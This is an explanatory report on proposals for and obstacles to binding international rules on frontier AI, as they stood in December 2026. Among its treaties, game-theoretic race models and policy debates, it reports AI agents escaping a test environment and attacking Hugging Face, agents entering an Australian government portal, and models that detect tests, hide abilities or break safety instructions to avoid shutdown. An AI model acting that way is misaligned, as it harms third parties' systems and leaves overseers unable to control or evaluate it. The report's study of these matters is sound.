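# International Regulation of Advanced AI: Proposals for Binding Global Rules and the Obstacles to Them

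## What an international rule on AI is, and what is in force

International regulation of advanced AI means rules that states agree on for the most capable AI systems and the companies that build them. Proposals range from shared testing standards to a ban on some systems, with inspectors to check that states comply. No binding global rule existed as of early December 2026. The closest equivalents were a European Union law backed by fines, a human rights treaty that had not yet taken effect, a new Chinese-led organisation, and many non-binding principles and declarations.

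### How a rule comes to bind a state

Because there is no world legislature, a state has a duty under international law only if it has agreed to it, apart from duties that come from customary law or decisions of the UN Security Council. States usually agree by treaty, which is a written agreement between states that binds them under international law. A treaty may also be called a convention, agreement or protocol, and the name makes no legal difference.

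The AI convention of the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union, illustrates each step. Negotiations took two years. They involved the member states, the EU and 11 non-members, including the United States and the Vatican, according to TRT World's *Council of Europe adopts first global treaty on Artificial Intelligence*. Ministers adopted the text in May 2024, which fixed the wording but did not bind any state. The treaty opened for signature in September 2024. A government that signs subject to later approval is obliged only not to defeat the treaty's purpose while it decides whether to be bound.

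A state gives full consent to a treaty by ratifying it, which means formally declaring itself a party. Most governments need approval at home first. An American president needs two thirds of the Senate. The EU needed the consent of the European Parliament, which gave it by 455 votes to 101 with 74 abstentions, European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* reported. When North Macedonia signed in May 2026, its government still had to compare the convention with national law before it could ratify, according to Meta.mk's *Македонија ја потпиша Рамковната конвенција на Советот на Европа за вештачка интелигенција*. Treaties often stall at this stage because the government that signed may lack the votes or lose office.

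A treaty enters into force only after enough states have ratified it, so a state that has already ratified may have to wait. The UN treaty on the biodiversity of the high seas needed 60 ratifications, reached that number in September 2025 and took effect in January 2026, as AZERTAC's *UN ‘high seas’ treaty clears ratification threshold* reported. The UN cybercrime treaty takes effect 90 days after the 40th ratification, according to AZERTAC. The AI convention needs only five ratifications, three of which must come from Council of Europe members.

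A state can sometimes join a treaty but exempt itself from part of it by making a reservation, a statement that excludes or alters a provision for that state alone. The treaty that the Council of Europe (2024) opened for signature permits only one kind of reservation, for federal states whose constitutions divide power between the centre and the regions. A party may also leave the treaty on a little over three months' notice.

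All of these rules bind governments. A treaty applies to a company in California or Hangzhou only through domestic law, which is why Article 1 of the convention obliges each party to "adopt or maintain" legislation or other measures that give it effect. If a state ratifies the convention but then passes no adequate law, the state breaches its obligation to the other parties, but the company has not violated the treaty.

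A framework convention is a treaty that sets aims and institutions first and leaves specific duties to later agreements, called protocols. States can join before they agree to anything burdensome, but they may never agree on the protocols. Soft law consists of agreed principles or standards that are not legally binding. A government that ignores them may damage its reputation, but other states have no legal claim against it.

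A state's own laws can also affect companies abroad. The EU's AI Act applies to any company that puts a model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. American export controls restrict supply by requiring a licence for certain advanced chips, including those made in foreign factories that use American technology.

### Frontier models and compute

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. General-purpose means that the same model can do different tasks, such as writing software and answering questions about medicine. A model at the frontier in 2024 was well behind it by 2026, which makes it hard to write a legal definition that lasts.

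Developers make such a model by training. A program with billions of adjustable numbers, or parameters, processes an enormous quantity of text, and the training procedure changes the numbers step by step so that the program predicts the text better. Further training then teaches it to follow instructions and carry out tasks. Compute is the calculation that this takes, and also the chips that supply it. The unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on real numbers, and engineers estimate the size of the main training run with a rule of thumb:

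training FLOP ≈ 6 × N × D

Here N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training text. The 6 arises because each parameter is used in about two operations per token when the model makes a prediction, and about four more when the training procedure works out how to adjust the parameter. The largest version of Llama 3.1, which the American company Meta released in 2024, had 405 billion parameters and trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Its training therefore took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Nvidia's H100, a chip of that period, can in theory perform roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, and achieves perhaps 40% of that in practice. At that rate, 16,000 of them would need about 69 days. The estimate leaves out later training and the computation used to run the finished model, both of which can be large.

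Few organisations can afford this. They include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI in the United States, and DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI in China. France has Mistral, whose models are capable but trail the leaders. *AI global governance needs China to sign on*, an opinion column in The Indian Express, goes further and says China is the only country besides the United States with genuine frontier capability.

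The supply of chips is concentrated too, though in different places. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the chips for large training runs, and Google designs its own. TSMC makes most of these chips in Taiwan, using machines from the Dutch company ASML and memory largely from South Korea. In China, Huawei designs chips and SMIC makes them, but export controls deny them the most advanced foreign equipment. So a rule on frontier models mainly needs the support of two governments, or several more if it relies on chips. Including Taiwan in any treaty would be awkward because it is not a member of the UN and most states do not recognise it.

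### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law is the first treaty devoted to AI that imposes general duties on its parties. It is not in force. Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, the treaty's entry in the Dutch government's database, listed 20 states and the EU as signatories in late October 2026. Fifteen of the states are Council of Europe members; the others are Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay. Only the EU had ratified the treaty, on 15 May 2026, a date the Council of Europe (2026) confirms.

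The EU's ratification counts as one of the five the convention needs, but not as one of the three that must come from Council of Europe member states, because the EU is not a member. No EU country has signed separately, so on the present list of signatories those three would have to come from states such as Norway, Switzerland, Ukraine or the United Kingdom. Even if four more signatories had ratified the day after that listing, the convention could not have entered into force before 1 February 2027 because of the three-month waiting period.

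Once it takes effect, the convention will apply in full to public authorities and to companies acting for them. Each party can choose whether to apply the convention's principles directly to other private companies, as Norway has declared it will, or to take "other appropriate measures", as Ukraine has declared it will. The EU has declared that it will meet this obligation through its AI Act, so its ratification, the only one to date, probably adds little to what companies in Europe already had to do.

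The convention's exemptions matter more for frontier AI. Article 3 lets a party choose not to apply the convention to activities that protect its national security, on the understanding that these respect international law and democratic institutions. The convention does not cover national defence. It also excludes research and development on systems "not yet made available for use", unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The convention would therefore mostly not apply to a laboratory's training and internal testing of a new model, although Article 25 still has the parties exchange information about risks that arise in research.

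Francesca Fanucci of the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, quoted in SecurityWeek, called the convention's principles "so overbroad and fraught with caveats" that she doubted they could be enforced. Her complaint is fair about the security exemption, because each government decides, at least at first, what its own national security covers. Faulting the convention for failing to control frontier models would be less fair, because its drafters did not set out to do that. The Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report* (2024) describes a focus on human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and the convention contains no compute threshold or required safety test for advanced models.

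Each party to the convention must give an independent national body the powers and resources to oversee compliance, and must report to a conference of the parties within two years of joining and periodically after that. Parties settle disputes by negotiation or another peaceful means they choose. The convention provides no international inspectors or penalties.

The treaty also does not bind either leading AI power. The United States signed it in September 2024 but has not ratified it. OhmyNews' *미국과 중국의 위험한 AI 질주... 빅테크들은 속도조절* notes that China is not among the countries that may sign, because it is not a member and took no part in the drafting. Once the treaty is in force, China could join by invitation, but only with the unanimous consent of the parties.

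### The instruments as they stood in December 2026

| Instrument | Legal force | Members or supporters | Coverage of frontier models | Means of enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe AI convention (2024) | Treaty, not in force | 20 states and the EU signed; only the EU has ratified | Only as AI systems in general; defence and most pre-release research excluded | National oversight bodies and reports to other parties |
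| EU AI Act (2024) | Binding EU law | 27 EU states; also foreign companies on the EU market | Yes, with extra duties for the most capable models | Fines and restrictions on sale |
| World AI Cooperation Organization agreement (2026) | Treaty; entry into force unclear | 38 signatories, including China and Russia | No specific duties reported | None reported |
| OECD AI Principles (2019, revised 2024) | Soft law | OECD members and some others | General principles only | Peer discussion and policy reviews |
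| UNESCO Recommendation on the Ethics of AI (2021) | Soft law | UNESCO's member states | General principles only | Voluntary assessments and reports |
| G7 Hiroshima principles and code of conduct (2023) | Soft law | G7, with wider support | Yes, advanced models are the subject | Voluntary company reports |
| AI summit declarations (from 2023) | Soft law | Varies by summit | Yes in some, notably Bletchley in 2023 | None |
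| UN General Assembly resolutions on AI | Recommendations | UN members; votes vary | General or military AI, no specific limits | None |

Of these, only the EU AI Act places enforceable duties on frontier developers. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Llama 3.1, released in 2024, took almost four times that much. The developer of such a model must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce serious risks, secure it against theft and report serious incidents. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. Like the convention, the Act does not cover military, defence and national security uses.

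Some jurisdictions where AI developers are based also have binding rules. California passed a law in 2025 that requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents. China registers algorithms, regulates generative AI services and requires providers to label synthetic content. But these are domestic laws, which a legislature or government can change without consulting other countries.

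The non-binding texts come closer to global membership. UNESCO's recommendation remains the most widely endorsed set of principles on AI ethics, according to Renata Dwan of the UN Foundation, interviewed in Goldberg's *The Evolution of AI Diplomacy at the UN*. The code from the G7, a group of seven large advanced economies, deals more directly with frontier development and asks companies to test advanced systems before and after release. At the 2023 Bletchley summit in Britain, the United States and China signed a declaration that acknowledged a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from frontier models. The United States and Britain then declined to sign the 2025 Paris declaration. The next summit is due in Geneva in June 2027, according to PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026).

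The UN General Assembly has passed resolutions on civilian and military AI and set up a scientific panel, the UN AI Panel. *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) cites two of the military resolutions, 78/241 and 79/239, which stress that existing international law applies to military uses of AI. Talks on a binding treaty against certain autonomous weapons began in 2014 but have not produced one yet.

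The OECD's definition of an AI system has no legal force, but it has already settled the meaning of a term that binding texts depend on. The convention's definition follows it almost word for word, and the AI Act's is close to it. The Indian Express column therefore slightly undersells the vocabulary when it dismisses much of this layer as "vocabulary without obligation".

The agreement founding the World AI Cooperation Organization commits its members to run an organisation together, and nothing in the accounts cited here suggests that it limits what their companies may build. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) reports that 29 countries, including Russia, Indonesia and Pakistan, signed it in Shanghai on 16 July. None belonged to the G7 or the EU, according to The Business Times' *Waico*. The organisation's aims include wider cooperation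 and better access to AI technology, according to *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), a notice from RCC, a communications body of post-Soviet states. China was the first to ratify the agreement, according to Brasil de Fato's *China é o primeiro país a ratificar criação de Organização Mundial* (2026). Klerk.ru's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* reports that Russia accepted it in November, when it had 38 signatories. The same report says that the agreement and the Russian decree both entered into force on 26 November, so it is unclear whether the treaty itself has taken effect.

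AI developers are thus bound only by regional or national rules, since the instruments with near-global support are not legally binding. This gap in binding coverage is wider for frontier models than for AI in general, because the EU has the most developed binding law but few frontier developers. Most of those developers are in the United States and China, which share no treaty limiting what the companies may train or release. The diplomatic initiatives of autumn 2026 had not changed this by early December.

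## Why national rules may not be enough, and the case against global ones

The gap in binding law would matter less if each country could protect itself with its own rules. Supporters of common rules doubt that countries can, for three reasons. An AI system built in one country can do harm in another, a state that restricts its developers may lose ground to one that does not, and developers may move to avoid rules they dislike.

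### Harm that crosses borders

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for developers worldwide. An agent is a model that carries out a task by taking actions, such as running programs, with little human direction. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, reported that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part. The attack went on for days until Hugging Face raised the alarm, according to Common Dreams' *Facing Up to the Existential Risk of Unaligned AI*. Nobody had asked the agents to do it. The damage was slight, but Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), warned in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that a more capable group with the same tendencies could have caused a catastrophe. He also said that Anthropic had had similar, less severe incidents.

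This is a weak example of cross-border harm, because Hugging Face is also an American company. A better example is a 2026 case in which a US company's agents entered an Australian government portal. Australia can make unauthorised access a crime, but the people who decided how to build and supervise the agents worked under American law.

Much of the writing on cross-border AI concerns what happens after a system is released. Homeland Security News Wire's *Who Is Accountable When AI Goes Global?* gives the example of cancer-detection software that was trained on patients in rich countries and misdiagnoses people elsewhere. Völkerrechtsblog points out that people in Nairobi can use a model within seconds of its release in Silicon Valley. A national rule could in principle prevent the misdiagnoses, because a health ministry with enough staff could test the software before hospitals bought it.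 But a ministry cannot regulate the tests a developer runs in a data centre in another country. The case for international rules is therefore strongest for what developers do before they release a model, a stage that the Council of Europe convention mostly leaves out.

States already owe each other some duties that apply to AI. A January 2024 article in Just Security argues that most international rules are general enough to cover new technology, as the International Court of Justice found when it applied the ban on the use of force to every kind of weapon. But it is difficult to hold a state responsible for a breach. According to Mondaq's *Cyber Operations, Artificial Intelligence And The Law Of State Responsibility*, the conduct must be attributable to the state and must violate one of its obligations. OpenAI is a private company, so its agents' conduct is not normally attributable to the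 United States.

A claim against the government would have to rest on due diligence, a state's duty to take reasonable steps to prevent serious harm that private actors on its territory are likely to cause abroad. Jon Truby counts this duty among the legal grounds for a shared emergency plan, according to the NUS Centre for International Law's summary of his argument, *We Need a Plan for When Superintelligent AI Breaks Loose*. But no court has decided how much testing or containment of an AI model is reasonable, and several governments dispute that the duty binds them in cyberspace. A treaty could set a definite standard, which the general duty lacks. Harold Koh, a former chief lawyer of the US State Department, and Walton argue in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call* (2026) that the companies' warnings demand urgent international legal work.

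### When restraint loses to racing

In *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*, the British peer Lord Hunt writes that Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said in January 2026 that he would advocate a pause if other companies and countries followed suit. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, said that even worried developers fear slowing down because a competitor could get ahead. Axios described the companies' situation as a prisoner's dilemma (*AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). A government could stop a race among its own companies by law, but it would then face the same problem with other governments.

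In a simple example, two states each choose whether to restrain their developers or let them race. The first number in each cell is State A's payoff and the second is State B's.

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

A gets 4 rather than 3 by racing if B restrains, and 1 rather than 0 if B races, so A does better by racing either way. The same goes for B. So both race and get 1 each, although both would prefer the 3 they would get if both restrained. If A alone passes a strict law, its payoff drops from 1 to 0.

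Now suppose that any racing, by one state or by both, brings a shared disaster with probability q, and that the disaster costs each state 10. Every payoff falls by 10q except where both restrain. If B restrains, A gets 3 by restraining and 4 − 10q by racing. Racing pays less when

4 − 10q < 3, which means q > 0.1

Above that level, neither state gains by abandoning mutual restraint. But mutual racing also remains stable. If B races, A gets 1 − 10q by racing and −10q by restraining, because B has already exposed both of them to the disaster, so A is still better off by 1 if it races. At q = 0.2, each state gets −1 if both race and 3 if both restrain themselves, but neither can move them from the first outcome to the second alone.

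What each state should do then depends on how far it trusts the other. If A thinks that B will restrain with probability p, its average payoff is 3p − 10q(1 − p) from restraint and 1 + 3p − 10q from racing. Restraint is the better choice if

p > 1/(10q)

At q = 0.2, A has to think B is more likely than not to show restraint. At q = 0.5, a 20% chance is enough. Game theorists call this an assurance problem. Inspections can help by raising p, and evidence about the danger can help by raising q, but the evidence has to convince both governments. If A puts q at 0.3 and B puts it at 0.05, B will race.

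The numbers are illustrative, and no one has measured the real ones. The threshold of 0.1 is the 1 point a state gains by racing alone divided by the 10 points it loses in a disaster. If it lost 100 points in a disaster, the threshold would be 0.01. The result also depends heavily on the assumption that one racer is as dangerous as two. If A could cut the probability of disaster by more than 0.1 by holding back, it would do better to do so even while B raced.

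Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modeled a race in more detail in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). They assumed that several teams were racing and asked how many precautions each would skip. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety level wins. The winner's system avoids disaster with a probability equal to its safety level. A team values its own safe win at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe win at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams.

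If all the teams know one another's capabilities and the leader is ahead by Δ, the runner-up can overtake a leader with safety level s by dropping its own safety just below s − Δ. The runner-up will prefer to lose only if s(1 − e) is at least s − Δ, where e is the enmity between the teams, so the leader can stay ahead only with a safety level of at most Δ/e. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the maximum is 0.4, which leaves a 60% chance of disaster. The risk rises as the lead shrinks or the enmity grows.

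The three also found that adding teams can raise the danger and, to their surprise, that information can too, because teams that know how close they are cut more corners. This does not contradict the two-state game, where information about the other side's conduct makes restraint possible. But if treaty inspections revealed how advanced each country's models were, and the treaty did not limit those models, the inspections could speed up the race.

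### Developers that move

The fear that developers will relocate is based more on experience with tax havens, and with shipowners who register their vessels in Panama or Liberia, than on anything a frontier developer has done. A company can easily change its legal seat, but its data centres, power supply and research staff are harder to move, and the United States can refuse to license the chips for a new site. A country with a large market can also impose rules on foreign companies, as the EU does through its AI Act. Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr, whose article PYMNTS summarises, propose that middle powers such as India, Japan and Brazil combine their markets and admit only developers that accept pre-release testing and independent audits.

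That would make relocation much less attractive. It would do less about a model that a developer trains and uses internally and never sells in those countries. A large developer could also withhold a product, and governments that depend on it might give in. Relocation is probably the weakest of the three arguments for a global rule, at least while frontier development needs enormous sites that few countries can host.

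### What the advocates ask for

On 28 July 2026 employees of the leading AI companies published a joint letter, "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatories at the start, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and 1,324 by early August, according to Willison. They included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The signatories worried that competition would push companies to automate AI research faster than anyone could manage the results. They wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" (quoted in Fortune, 2026) and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools. They did not ask for a pause, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes, or for a treaty. The letter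 is good evidence that people inside the companies think unilateral restraint will fail, but it does not specify what rule they would accept.

In September, Amodei went further, writing that companies must slow how fast they improve their models. He argued that an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used the time well. His plan has three steps. First, each frontier company gives independent evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's, which he committed Anthropic to doing immediately. Second, companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of improvement, with government help where competition law prevents this. Third, democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, to the extent that they can verify compliance.

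*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) outlined legislation that would include a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors. Amodei still called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because an authoritarian state might develop the technology first.

In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, Andrea Miotti, founder of the campaign group ControlAI, argues against merely pacing the development of superintelligence. He defines superintelligence as fully autonomous AI that could outcompete humanity and that no human could control. If such a system would be fatal, he argues, reaching it more slowly does not help. Because it would threaten every country wherever it was built, he says the ban must be worldwide, beginning with agreements between pairs of states. His June essay for Persuasion calls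 for haste because building superintelligence would now take an industrial effort large enough for outsiders to notice, but better algorithms and chips could make that effort too small to monitor within a few years.

Amodei and Miotti both think that today's race is dangerous, but they disagree about whether careful developers can build very advanced AI safely. Amodei believes they can, and writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to think otherwise. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it. That seems right, because Amodei explains why care lowers the risk but not why it would lower it enough. Miotti's argument also has a gap, because a ban needs a line that developers can recognise before they cross it, and "no human can control" describes AI that has already crossed it.

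Some advocates want national governments to act without waiting for a treaty. Aguirre (2026), in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, asks every country to license AI developers, make executives criminally liable for serious harm, halt recursive self-improvement and shut non-compliant companies out of its market. Aguirre heads the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against extreme risks from technology. If enough countries with large markets did all this, the result might closely resemble a global rule, although nothing would oblige any of them to keep it up.

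### The case against

The most basic objection is that nobody knows whether the danger is real. Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence*, a reply to Miotti, argues that no realistic account of the technology supports the fear of machines that take over. It also argues that the catastrophes AI might prevent should be taken into account. The same models that could help someone design a deadly virus could help others develop a vaccine quickly, and a ban might block both uses. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, also cited the lack of knowledge about AI, telling the UN Security Council that "you cannot govern a technology you do not understand," as quoted in IPS Journal.

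Advocates answer that governments have to act on risks before they are certain. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports that Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%, and that the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton has estimated 10–20%, with no deadline. These figures are personal judgements, and they lie near the threshold in the game above only because of the payoffs chosen there. But doubting them is not enough to rule out precaution, because even a small probability justifies some if the possible loss is large enough, though the possible benefits forgone must also be weighed. The reply to Miotti itself favours government standards, and independent experts who test and approve the more powerful systems. Uncertainty is therefore a strong objection to prohibiting something that nobody has built, but a much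 weaker one to testing or incident reporting.

Others suspect the motives of the companies that ask for rules. Vice President JD Vance called their pleas for regulation a Trojan horse, according to Common Dreams' *Trump Stupidity and Recklessness vs Superintelligence*. The Chinese newspaper *Global Times* saw Amodei's plan as an attempt to hold China back through "regulatory monopolies", as quoted by Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Regulation can favor large companies because they can spread the cost of audits and evaluators over large revenues, whereas new competitors cannot. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei wrote, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. A threshold that exempts small developers would address part of this concern, but it would not help a company trying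 to become the next frontier developer, which would face the full cost just as it began to threaten the leaders.

Dean Ball of the Foundation for American Innovation worries more about governments. According to Marketing AI Institute, he argues that nobody can prove superintelligence is safe without building it, so a ban that lasts until it is proved safe would require one authorised institution to build it. That would give a group of governments, which already have armies and police, control of the most powerful technology ever made. He thinks that would be the worst way to build it.

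*Isn't this handing too much power to governments?*, from If Anyone Builds It, gives the usual reply that states already have the power to ban dangerous technology, and that treaties on chemical and nuclear weapons did not lead to totalitarianism. This answers a general fear of state power but not Ball's argument, which is about the institution that would do the research. His argument applies to the October 2025 open letter, whose signatories wanted a prohibition until scientists agreed that development could be safe. It has little force against a ban with no exception for an official project, or against rules on testing.

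President Trump has summed up the rivalry argument as "Whoever wins AI wins." Anthropic's paper on AI leadership in 2028 gives a fuller version, arguing that the countries that lead in AI can shape the norms for its use, so democracies must lead and should protect their advantage in computing power. On this view, a state that slows down risks not only losing sales but also having to live under rules written by its rival.

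ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, published in December 2026, tests the assumption that if American AI development slowed, China would keep its pace and overtake the United States. It estimates that Chinese developers are about six or seven months behind, and that the gap would be 13 or 14 months if they could not follow American work. They follow it partly by distillation, or training one model on the outputs of another, and partly by adopting methods that American companies have shown to work. If American companies held each new model back for an extra six months, their Chinese competitors would lose about six months of material to learn from. Limits on American companies' computing power would shrink the American lead but probably not eliminate it.

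These estimates describe a situation that has never occurred, and Chinese developers might adapt. If the estimates are roughly right, they weaken both the rivalry argument and one of the arguments for a treaty. ChinaTalk concludes that the United States could regulate without an agreement. In the two-state game, the leader's payoff from restraining alone, before counting any disaster, would then be higher than 0. If it were higher than 1, the leader would do better to restrain even while its rival raced, and with q above 0.1 it would restrain whatever the rival did. But unilateral restraint cannot stop the rival from causing the disaster, so the United States would still want Chinese limits. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, warns that China will not accept a deal that keeps it in second place permanently.

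Other critics of global rules see an advantage in national differences. Singapore relies on voluntary frameworks and testing tools, India on non-binding guidelines and the EU on a detailed law. If one approach fails, others can learn from it, whereas a mistake in a global treaty would bind everyone and take years to correct. Louis Brandeis, a US Supreme Court justice, gave the classic version of this argument in 1932, when he wrote that a single state could serve as a laboratory and try new policies "without risk to the rest of the country". The best reply is that some experiments with AI rules would put other countries at risk. Countries can safely experiment with rules on AI in hospitals or hiring, because their own residents bear most of the consequences, but not with rules for containing agents that can attack foreign networks.

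A treaty need not make all national laws alike. The IPS Journal article, by a former chief of staff at the OECD, cites that organisation's convention against bribery as an example. Its members write their own laws in their own legal traditions, and reviewers check whether the outcomes are equivalent. A similar treaty on AI would keep some of the variety among national laws if its members could agree on how to measure outcomes. Reviewers can look at investigations and convictions for bribery, but there is no agreed measure yet for the safety of a frontier model.

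The last objection comes from people who want tougher treatment of AI companies. When Finland and Norway led a call in September 2026 for states to consider a global AI institution, Matthias Spielkamp of the Berlin campaign group AlgorithmWatch said politicians had misread the problem, because society was losing control of the companies, not the technology. He said a worldwide agreement would take years to negotiate, and the companies could carry on as before in the meantime. According to cash.ch, he wants the EU and the US government to enforce European legislation and existing laws against hacking now, and he thinks prison sentences for executives or fines in the billions would soon end the companies' recklessness.

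The former OECD official replies that governments can act quickly when they want to. They set up the International Energy Agency soon after the 1973 oil shock and created the Financial Action Task Force in 1989 to combat money laundering. But neither body began with the power to forbid a company's main line of research. Lee Jae-min, a law professor at Seoul National University, shares Spielkamp's estimate of the time needed. Lee suggests in *Can a US-China AI hotline prevent the unthinkable?* that rivals can at least agree on emergency channels between governments in the meantime.

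Spielkamp is surely right that enforcement can start sooner than a treaty, but how much it can achieve is less clear. Laws against hacking usually require proof that a person intended to gain access, which prosecutors would struggle to provide if agents attacked a target that nobody had chosen. Liability for negligence fits better, but it generally applies after the damage. European law can also bind OpenAI because OpenAI sells in Europe, but it can't bind a military laboratory in a country outside Europe or a developer that does no business in Europe.

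## A scientific panel to establish shared facts

Governments that disagree about how dangerous frontier AI is will struggle to agree on a rule for it. One remedy is a body of scientists whose findings they all accept. The usual model is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which two UN bodies founded in 1988. The UN created a panel for AI in 2025, but gave governments a much smaller role than they have in the IPCC.

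### How the IPCC works

The IPCC assesses published research and does none of its own. Its authors are unpaid, and its 195 member governments control the first and last stages of each report.

Experts draft an outline for each report, and governments approve it. Governments and observer organisations nominate authors, and a bureau of scientists elected by the governments chooses among them. Outside experts review the first draft, experts and governments review the second, and the authors have to respond to the comments. For the 2021 report on the physical science of climate change, 234 authors dealt with about 78,000 comments.

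Government delegates then approve the summary for policymakers line by line, by consensus. The authors attend and can refuse wording that contradicts the underlying chapters. Delegates accept the chapters as a whole and cannot edit them.

A government finds it hard to disown a text that its own delegates approved. Saudi Arabia and Russia, both large oil exporters, joined the consensus on the 2021 summary, including its statement that it was "unequivocal" that humans had warmed the planet. At the Katowice climate conference in December 2018, those two countries, Kuwait and the United States refused to "welcome" an IPCC report on 1.5°C of warming and wanted only to "note" it. All four had joined in approving its summary two months earlier, although the United States said then that this did not mean it endorsed the findings. Three years later, in Glasgow, governments included one of the report's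 main figures in their joint decision, which stated that keeping warming to 1.5°C required cutting carbon dioxide emissions by 45% from 2010 levels by 2030.

Approval does not bind a later government, though. President Trump ordered the United States out of the IPCC altogether in January 2026.

The procedure is also slow. Governments approved the outline of the 2021 report in September 2017. The synthesis report that ended that cycle came out in March 2023, more than eight years after the previous synthesis. At meetings in 2024 and 2025, governments could not agree on when the next set of reports should appear. Some wanted them in time for a 2028 review of progress under the Paris Agreement, and others wanted more time.

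Line-by-line approval also affects the wording. Robert Stavins, a Harvard economist, helped lead the chapter on international cooperation for a 2014 report. He complained in an open letter that delegates had deleted almost three quarters of the summary's text on the subject, because any government could block a sentence that made it uncomfortable. Delegates at the same session cut figures that sorted emissions by countries' income. The full chapters kept this material, but the summary lost passages about who should do what about climate change. In an AI report, delegates would probably fight hardest over any sentence that identified one country's companies as the source of a danger.

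### How the UN AI Panel works

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, or UN AI Panel, grew out of a recommendation by a UN advisory body that had spent nearly a year looking for gaps in international discussions of AI, according to Minkara (2026), of the UN's information centre in Washington. The General Assembly created the panel without a vote on 26 August 2025, in resolution 79/325. The resolution also set up the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a regular meeting at which governments discuss the panel's reports.

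Anyone could apply to join the panel, and more than 2,600 people did. The Secretary-General proposed 40 of them for the General Assembly to appoint. No more than two members could share a nationality or an employer. The United States, China and Germany have two members each, and 34 other countries have one. The members come from companies and governments as well as universities, and they serve until February 2029.

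Consensus on the panel ended in February 2026, when the General Assembly approved the list of appointees by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and the other 74 member states abstained or did not vote. The American delegate called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate and said that AI governance was not for the UN to dictate. The panel had not yet met, so the United States was objecting to the institution rather than its findings. Two Americans still sit on the panel because members serve in a personal capacity.

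On paper, the panel is more independent than the IPCC. Each member has promised not to take instructions from any government or other source. The panel's press release *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) makes clear that the UN has no power to review or approve the findings. Governments do not vote on the text. UN staff help with drafting, but they answer to the panel on matters of content.

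The panel's finances look less secure. In its preliminary report, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) thanked Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a philanthropic organisation, for contributions that made its work possible. Any of these donors could stop paying, and neither of the two leading AI powers, the United States and China, is among them. There is no evidence that the donors influenced the findings.

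The panel's mandate has two limits that matter for a global rule. Its reports must be "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive", so it may describe options but not tell governments which to choose. It must also leave out military AI, so governments will need other sources on how an armed rival might use a frontier model. The panel interprets this exclusion as covering chemical and biological misuse too, to the extent that it concerns the military domain.

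### What the panel has found

The preliminary report came out on 1 July 2026, about three months after the panel's first meeting. The members had met once in person, for three days, and more than 60 times online. They left wider consultation with outside experts for later. The text represents their broad consensus, but no member has to endorse every point.

The panel's main conclusion is that policymakers face an "evidence dilemma". They need evidence to make good decisions about AI, but by the time they have it, it may be too late to act. The best score on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, rose from 19% in January 2025 to 88% in 2026. The panel also cites a study that found the length of certain software tasks leading systems can complete had been doubling every four to seven months.

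Testing has not kept up, which the panel attributes partly to developers designing most of the safety tests for their own models. Government experts mainly see the results that developers choose to share, so assurance of safety "largely depends on developer goodwill". Some models can also detect when they are being tested and might hide a dangerous ability. The panel says there is no scientific guarantee that AI agents will follow their instructions, and cites laboratory experiments in which systems broke safety instructions to avoid being shut down.

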